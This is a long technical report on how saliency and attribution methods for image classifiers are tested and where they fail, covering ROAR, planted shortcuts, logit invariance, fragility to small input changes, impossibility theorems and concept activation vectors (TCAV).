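Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far accuracy falls just because deleting pixels makes images look unnatural. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the first model's accuracy fell mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

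Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks. The researchers made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If a method ranks the pixels well, these networks should do worse than networks trained after random deletion.

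On ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and guided backpropagation generally did no better than random deletion or an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages scores over noisy copies of the image, often did worse than a single gradient. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

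Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest. Deleting the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%, so the two experiments together show how much information the pixels at each end of a ranking contain. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on the bird photographs, where a network trained on complete images reached 66.65%.

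| Ranking | Only the top 10% of pixels kept | Only the bottom 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 38.12% |
| Gradient | 57.51% | 56.08% |
| IG | 62.64% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.59% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 55.03% | 9.23% |

The pixels that IG ranks highest are far more informative than a random selection. IG fails ROAR because the pixels it ranks lowest are almost as informative. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked the scores from most positive to most negative, so the lowest-ranked pixels have large negative scores rather than scores near zero. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by size alone, all three basic methods did slightly better than random deletion. The finding that gradients are no better than chance therefore applies to signed rankings, and signs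 may mean little in photographs. But squaring alone explains only a small part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared.

### What retraining confounds

The network retrained for ROAR may solve the task differently from the original. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that relies entirely on a feature x1 when another feature, x2, predicts the label equally well. A correct map gives all the credit to x1. After x1 is removed, a new model can reach the same accuracy using x2, so ROAR would count the correct map as a failure.

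The artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR illustrate the same gap. Each example has 16 features, and feature i has the value

x_i = a_i·z/10 + d_i·η + ε_i/10

The label is positive if z is above zero. Only the first four features contain z, because a_i is zero for the others. All 16 features share the noise η, and each also has its own noise ε_i. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares. They then deleted features according to what they regarded as the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 that don't contain z. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

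Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But the least-squares solution also gives weight to the 12 features without z, because they contain the shared noise and the model can use them to subtract that noise, so the original model did depend on them. Retraining shows which features a model needs to predict the label, but a particular model may also use others.

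ROAR also favours maps with certain shapes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs and found that when IG or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, perhaps because its maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its result rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

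Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this is a general problem. Blurring a map without using the network or the data can't add information about the network, yet it often improves the ROAR score. They found the link between blurry maps and good scores on three image datasets, and also in ROAD, a variant of the test. A plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the test deletes every second pixel of a bird, the remaining pixels still show the bird. With a blurred map, the test deletes whole patches, so a new network has no nearby pixels from which to infer the missing part.

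Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. The large lead of those two methods in the 2018 ranking may therefore come partly from the shape of the regions they delete. The positions of the deleted pixels could also help a retrained network, because they depend on what the first network computed from the image.

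### Sensitivity where a digit could have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, rank pixels by the size of the gradient, which avoids the problem with signs. Their version of the test, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking should score about zero.

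Small fully connected networks scored above zero on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. ResNets scored below zero on two sets of photographs when fewer than 40% of the pixels remained. For these networks, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest.

Networks did much better after adversarial training, which teaches them to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool them. With 20% of the pixels kept, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after standard training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

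Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR still assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

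Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on BlockMNIST, and setting the null block to zero left almost all predictions unchanged. The gradients of networks with standard training still highlighted both blocks, as did IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion. In some images, LRP highlighted only the null block.

Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that an image's map highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. The square pattern was unchanged, so it could not have caused the leakage by itself.

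They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified case, which we can work through with ten input values. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are zero. Up to a constant factor, the network in their proof then computes

f = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

If x3 is 1, the output is 2, and if x3 is −1, the output is −2. The network classifies every example correctly, but its output depends on the first five values only through their sum. The gradient is therefore equally large for all five and zero for the other five. The gradient correctly rules out the positions where a signal never occurs, but doesn't show that the signal in this example is at x3.

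The gradient accurately measures sensitivity, since raising x1 would change the output in the same way as raising x3. A network that must detect a digit in two places will react to changes in both. But the gradient doesn't show where the evidence is in a particular image. In the ten-value example, gradient times input attributes the output entirely to x3 because the other values are zero. This method doesn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the null block isn't empty.

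Some of the highlighting may reflect a real effect of the null block. The unchanged predictions don't rule this out, because a logit can change without changing the prediction, and occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered.

After adversarial training, every method except LRP produced maps that highlighted only the digit. The maps therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as on the method, and a later section discusses why.

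### Networks that must use a planted mark

Planting a feature in the training images doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background was meant to be the only correct answer. They found that a network trained on it could also classify the animals accurately without the background.

To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues first destroy the connection between the original image and its label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird says nothing about the label. They then altered every image with the positive label in one of five ways:

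- They blurred the outer part of the image.
- They dimmed the centre.
- They shifted the colours in a vertical stripe.
- They added random noise to a vertical stripe.
- They added a small text watermark.

A network can now do better than chance only by using the alteration. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way and kept the 70% that reached an accuracy above 95%. For each map, they calculated the share of the scores that fell in the altered region:

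share = (sum of |score| inside the region) / (sum of |score| over the whole image)

The share of a map's scores that falls inside the region should be close to 100%, however large the region is. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values and was run in a gradient-based version, did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, an average of 69% of SHAP's scores fell inside it, compared with 40% for a random map.

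The measure is strict because many small scores can outweigh a few large ones. If a watermark covers 5 of 100 pixels and each of them scores 10, while the other 95 each score 1, only 34% of the total is on the watermark, although a viewer would spot it at once. But the strictness of the measure doesn't explain two patterns in the failures. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the alteration, yet only SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly rose with accuracy. Making an alteration easier to see also didn't consistently raise the scores.

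A network can recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark, so the correct answer for those images is the place where the watermark would have been. The methods were also often worse at detecting a missing watermark than one that was present. LIME, for example, hides parts of an image, so it can easily remove a watermark but can't easily add a missing one.

Zhou and colleagues then let the bird count as well, by keeping each original label with a probability r and otherwise switching it. The right division of credit is now less obvious, but Shapley values set a limit. Suppose a network is always right when it can see the alteration, is right with a probability of at most r when it sees only the bird, and guesses with 50% accuracy when it sees neither. The alteration's contribution is the average of what it adds to nothing and what it adds to the bird:

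contribution ≥ ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½·(1.5 − r)

The two contributions add up to 0.5, the gain over guessing, so the alteration should receive a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r is 0.8. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, and plain gradients stayed in the permitted range only for images that contained the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other alterations, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate the values that define the limit.

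Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before relying on its maps, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a more controlled, fully synthetic test, so the correct attribution doesn't depend on assumptions about natural images. It acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive next to real data and networks. Any failure on the test exposes a clear fault in the method, but a method that passes may still fail on photographs.

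### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests knew what they were looking for, but a hospital that buys a classifier may not know that the model relies on a tag in the corner of the X-rays. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut to someone who doesn't suspect it.

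They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to assess X-rays of knees and to name dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the shortcut, they called the network a "spurious model". For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every class and shortcut.

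They then compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut, using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for images with the tag. For the normal network, a high value is a false alarm, because the map marks a tag the network doesn't rely on.

| Method | Hands, shortcut network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, shortcut network | Dogs, normal network |
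|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they also mark it, often almost as strongly, when the network doesn't. The ideal map is blank except for the tag. For the dogs, the normal network's plain gradient map is closer to this ideal than the shortcut network's. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The exact values need some caution because the ideal map may also resemble any map that is mostly blank.

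Guided backpropagation has the highest value in every column, including those for normal networks, where its maps come closest to showing a shortcut. Results from shortcut networks alone would make it look like the best method.

An analyst who doesn't suspect a tag may see only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the shortcut network's maps for such images with those of a normal network. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks, with an SSIM of 0.64 to 0.75 depending on the task, so its maps would do little to alert the analyst. For the other methods, the SSIM was only 0.32 to 0.42, but two normal networks might also produce different maps, and the differences don't reveal the tag because it is absent from these images.

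All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A pixel map is poorly suited to this kind of shortcut because a viewer who sees the background highlighted can't tell whether the network responds to the blur or to the grass.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut. If the explanations differ reliably, they contain information about the shortcut. But an analyst with a single suspect network has no clean network to compare it with, so this information may be of little use in practice.

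Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

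| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more cautious about the shortcut network, but not enough to reject it (the median was 3). Only people who had received both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected it. Those scores came from TCAV, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept the user defines with example images, so the user must already have thought of the tag to test for it.

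Someone who suspects that a network relies on a tag can test this more simply by pasting the tag onto other images and seeing whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their networks. Maps helped most with visible shortcuts that people already knew about, which are also the easiest to check without a map.

### Agreement with human marks

Another common test compares a map with marks made by people. For example, a radiologist might outline the diseased area on a chest X-ray, and researchers could then divide the overlap between the map and the outline by the total area they cover together. If the outline contains 100 pixels, the map contains 150, and 60 belong to both, the result is 60/190, or about 0.32. Comparing the outline with a second radiologist's in the same way would provide a human benchmark, since even experts don't agree perfectly.

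A map that falls short of the benchmark may be wrong about the network, or it may accurately show that the network relies on something radiologists would not outline. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A correct map of that network would probably score badly, while a map that outlined the bones could score better even if the network had not used them.

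Zhou and colleagues distinguish a map's plausibility, which is whether it looks reasonable to people, from its faithfulness, which is whether it describes what the network does. Agreement with people supports a map's plausibility but not its faithfulness. The same applies to the ImageNet tests that used boxes around objects, since a network might have recognised a boat by the water around it.

If maps help people understand a network, seeing them should help people predict what it will do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe two experiments that tested this in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. In one, maps didn't improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. In the other, maps only slightly improved people's predictions of a network's output for new images. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the maps may seem meaningful to people while having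 little to do with the network.

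## Can the same behaviour give different maps, and the same map different behaviour?

Two image classifiers can give the same class probabilities for every possible image and still have different saliency maps. Two networks can also have the same map for an image but respond in opposite ways to the same change in that image. Both problems follow from short mathematical arguments, so they don't come from an unlucky choice of dataset. How serious they are depends on which output the map is computed for and what a user wants to learn from it.

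### Adding one function to every logit

Many saliency maps explain a logit, while most users care about the predicted class or its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the logits can change a great deal while the probabilities stay the same. The softmax function computes the probability of class i from the logits f_1, f_2 and so on:

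p_i = exp(f_i) / (sum over j of exp(f_j))

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit f_i(x) leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the input changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g.

Consider an image with two pixels and a network whose logits are 2·x1 for "cat" and x1 for "dog". The second pixel plays no role. Now let g = 5·x2. At the input (1, 1), we get:

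| | Original network | With 5·x2 added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat and dog | 2 and 1 | 7 and 6 |
| Probability of cat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the cat logit minus the dog logit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of cat | (0.27, 0) | (0.27, 0) |

The map for the cat logit now ranks the second pixel first, although no change to that pixel can affect the probabilities. A deletion test that measured logits wouldn't expose the error, because setting x2 to zero lowers the cat logit from 7 to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in deletion tests. Since g can be any function, setting g = t − f_cat can also turn the cat logit into any function t, such as the brightness of one corner of the image.

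The last two rows of the table show two repairs. In the difference between two logits, g cancels. It also cancels in the log-probability, because

∇log p_i = ∇f_i − (sum over j of p_j · ∇f_j)

and the probabilities p_j add up to 1. With two classes, this equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p_i, so it almost disappears when the network is confident. At a probability of 0.999, it is a thousandth of the gradient of the difference. A logit difference doesn't shrink in this way, but it explains only why the network preferred "cat" to one other class, which the user has to choose.

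Sarpong and Commey argue that integrated gradients (IG) satisfies the axiom of implementation invariance because gradients depend only on a function's inputs and outputs. Adding g doesn't violate this axiom, since the two networks have different logits. But the axiom doesn't guarantee that networks with the same probabilities will have the same logit maps. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the part common to all the logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best? (2023)* warns that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same output probabilities but very different logit gradients.

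*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores (2023)* demonstrates the problem on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. A deliberate alteration to the network made maps based on logits highlight the upper left corner, whatever the class, but left maps based on probabilities unchanged. Logits may still be the better choice on unaltered networks. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions (2024)*, gradient-based and IG-type methods located their targets better when they explained logits, perhaps because a confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes.

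If the gradients of logits can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often look meaningful in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading exp(f_i) as proportional to how often an image x and class i occur together. The gradient of the cat logit then shows which changes would make the image a more typical picture of a cat, according to the classifier's implicit model of cat pictures. To test this, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with an extra objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured, and they became less structured when they moved the implicit model away from the real distribution. The extra objective lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If their hypothesis is right, a clear outline of a cat may show what cats look like rather than what the network uses to tell them from dogs.

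### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the encoding of the input instead of the logits. Suppose one program stores black as 0 and white as 1, and another stores them as −1 and 0. The same network works for both if we adjust the biases in its first layer. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, and a constant shift m,

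w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so all activations, predictions and gradients stay the same. But gradient times input changes. Take the function 2·x1 + x2 and an image with a white first pixel and a black second one. In the first encoding, the input is (1, 0) and the scores are 2 and 0. In the second, the input is (0, −1), the function becomes 2·x1 + x2 + 3, and the scores are 0 and −1. The output is 2 both times, but all the attribution has moved from the white pixel to the black one.

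Kindermans and colleagues found the same on handwritten digits. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings, while gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. IG with a black baseline also gave identical maps, because the value for black shifted with the data. But when they shifted the input by a checkered pattern instead of a uniform value, the pattern appeared in the IG map with every baseline they tried.

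With IG, a user can avoid all of these failures by shifting the baseline together with the input. The distance between them then stays the same, as do the gradients along the path, so the map can't change. The result is better evidence against fixed rules for choosing a baseline than against IG itself. Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline, so its scores depend on which colour has the value zero.

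### Networks that agree on real data

Logit differences and matching baselines don't help if two networks differ only on inputs that never occur. Suppose two pixels, x1 and x2, have the same value in every real image. The functions x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 then give the same output on those images, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent (2020)* generalises this argument. If the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of possible inputs, a function with fixed values on that surface can have any derivatives at right angles to it. A developer could therefore train a model to produce harmless-looking maps without changing its decisions on real data.

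Maps can also differ without any such intention. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms and differ only in the random seed used for training. All performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation (2026)* argues that the type of model matters more than such training noise. With that noise removed by design, models of the same type ranked features identically, while models of different types often disagreed despite equivalent predictions. The paper acknowledges that neural networks also disagreed with one another, which its theory doesn't explain.

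In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about ranking correlated inputs. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to all of them. A method must either change its ranking when someone retrains the model or report a tie. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models. The average is more stable, but it describes the group, and the model in use may rely on x1 alone.

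### Small changes to one image

A map can also change between two almost identical images given to the same network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. For plain gradients, IG and DeepLIFT, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. With changes designed to move the map, they shifted the highlighted area in a photograph of a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

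Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target map and adjusted a photograph step by step to bring its map closer to that target, penalizing any change in the network's output. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat photograph. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including IG and guided backpropagation, and typically changed the outputs by only about 0.001.

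Both groups trace the fragility to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For example, if the output is the distance from the origin, √(x1² + x2²), it equals 0.1 at both (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. On a circle of radius 10, a step of the same length turns the gradient by less than one degree.

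In a ReLU network, these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map after replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(β·z))/β, which rounds off the kink. For such a network, they prove that between two inputs with the same output,

change in the gradient's direction ≤ β · C · d

where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. Lowering β tightens this limit, and in their tests it recovered the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 noisy copies of each image, while the softplus method takes a single backward pass. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, though with much less success.

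The drawback of smoothing is that the new map describes a softened copy of the network rather than the one that makes the prediction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps (2026)* instead recommends reducing the curvature of the network itself during training. For a model with one layer, it derives limits on how much gradient and IG maps can change, and both limits tighten as the weights and the curvature of the activation function shrink.

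Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a fragile map isn't necessarily wrong. If the network is sensitive to the truck in one image and to the cloud in the other, the correct gradients must differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats manipulable attributions as a case where several explanations fit the same facts equally well. That description seems too strong for manipulated images, since a chosen output has a definite gradient at each image. It fits the altered logits better, because the probabilities don't determine the logits' gradients.

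### Three functions with one score

The reverse problem, in which different behaviour produces the same map, arises from completeness, the property that makes IG scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. If a function has only one input, it has only one score, and completeness fixes this score at F(x) − F(x′). The score then depends on the output at two points and on nothing else. Consider three small ReLU networks:

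A = ReLU(x)

B = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

C = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

All three output 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1.

| Network | IG score at x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |

A and C both have an IG score of 1, so the score doesn't help someone predict whether a slightly higher x would raise the output. Suppose they answer "yes" with probability q whenever the score is 1. They are right about A with probability q and about C with probability 1 − q. The average is 1/2 for any q, the same as if they ignored the score and tossed a coin.

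Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a much more general result of this kind. A user sees a method's scores and has to decide between two statements about the model, for instance that raising a certain input would raise the output or that it would lower it. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. IG and SHAP meet both conditions.
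- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks.

Under these assumptions, no rule for turning scores into answers does better than guessing in the worst case. In that case, the rule's chance of recognising the first statement when it is true and its chance of recognising the second when it is true add up to at most 1.

For IG, we can extend the one-input example to a network F with any number of inputs. Let h be a function that depends only on input j, has the same value at the baseline and at the actual input, and is steep near the actual input. C − A is such a function, since it is 0 at both points and has a slope of −3 at x = 1. For h, IG gives every other input a score of zero, and by completeness input j also gets zero. Because IG is linear, F + h has the same scores as F, yet a suitable h can make the output rise or fall with input j near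 the actual input. The class of models is rich enough for this argument if it contains F + h, which a network can compute with only a few more ReLUs.

The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but IG has both.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all models in the class, so it doesn't show that IG always misleads. Training may seldom produce a network with a component like h, but a user can't tell from the map alone whether a given network has one.

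Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the table, they correctly predict the direction of the change in all three networks. But a gradient describes the output only near the current input, so for other networks its prediction can be wrong for a step of this size.

### Asking the model, or asking for less

The simplest way to find out what the network does at x = 1.1 is to run it on that input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than complex attribution methods. This can take many runs, since a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to change one at a time. Direct queries are therefore most useful when someone has a specific change in mind, such as removing a hospital tag from an X-ray.

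A map may also be adequate for a narrower question. The IG score of 1 gives exactly how far the output would fall if x returned to the baseline, though it doesn't show what A, B or C does at 1.1. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it could improve decisions on a specified task. One of its measures is the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation. If a network is equally likely to be A or C, the best possible accuracy at predicting the direction of change is 50% with or without the IG score, so the score has no value for this task.

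Another reply is to restrict the models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a user who has already seen the prediction with a less complex set of possible functions. Complexity here is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because knowing a function's value and slope at one point hardly restricts it elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the function's gradients and curvature are low.

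High curvature makes a map fragile and also limits what it can predict. Suppose the gradient for one input is 1 and the second derivative never exceeds K in size. If the input rises by d, the output changes by d, give or take at most K·d²/2. With d = 0.1 and K = 2, the output must rise by between 0.09 and 0.11. With K = 30, the change can be anything from −0.05 to 0.25, so the gradient doesn't determine even whether the output rises or falls.

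Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply the missing information, for example by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. Without such information, they consider current local explanations meaningless and doubt that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. Their verdict depends on judging explanations by how much they tell someone about the function as a whole. The gradient is still a full answer for someone who asks only how very small changes to one input affect the output.

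A correct map can lead to a wrong conclusion even for linear models, whose gradient is the same everywhere. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that popular attribution methods give non-zero scores to inputs that have no statistical association with the label. The model may use such an input only to subtract noise, as in the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues. The map then correctly shows that the model uses the input, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the input contains signal when it contains only noise.

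## How can a gradient be tied to a named concept instead of a pixel?

A saliency map can highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the outline or the colour. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful map shows only where a model focused, not what it focused on. The viewer has to infer which feature mattered and can easily get it wrong.

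Researchers look for a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept. They can get this direction from example images or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They then use the gradient to estimate how the output would change if the activations moved in that direction.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, the method behind the concept scores in the dog-breed study, is short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

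1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets, record the activations in one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 that is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra photograph, compute the sensitivity of the zebra logit to stripes.
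5. Count the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

The formulas for the last two steps are

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

where a is the layer's activation vector for the image x, and h(a) is the class logit. The sensitivity is a directional derivative, meaning the rate at which the logit rises when the activations take a tiny step in the direction v.

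Consider a layer with only two activations. Suppose they average (4, 5) on striped photographs and (1, 1) on random ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). (Some versions of the method use this difference between averages instead of training a classifier.) Five zebra photographs then give:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
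| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 suggests that the concept usually raises the logit, a score near 0 suggests that the concept usually lowers the logit, and a score of 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

TCAV uses separate measurements for two of the questions from the start of the report. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the layer contains information about stripes, and the gradient shows whether the stripes direction influences the output. Kim and colleagues also compared the classifiers' accuracy across layers and found that colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers.

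The score doesn't show whether the zebra photographs contain stripes. The formula multiplies the gradient by v and doesn't measure how striped the image is, so a photograph in which thick fog hides the zebra's stripes can count towards a high score.

### Stripes, zebras and captions

Kim and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. They found that striped textures mattered for classifying zebras, red for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The method also exposed biases, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". In many of these tests, they trained the concept classifier to separate a concept from related ones instead of from random images. When stripes are separated from other textures, for example, the score measures how important stripes are relative to those textures.

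Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed the test. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, and they call the average of these random scores the null score.

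Repeating the training doesn't help if the concept images are misleading. If most of the striped photographs show shirts, every run will learn a direction that is partly about shirts, and that may be why the scores agree across runs. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they ranked photographs of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the images of CEOs contained suits and ties.

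The best evidence for TCAV in the 2017 paper comes from an experiment where the right answer was approximately known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. They then estimated how much each network relied on the picture itself by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

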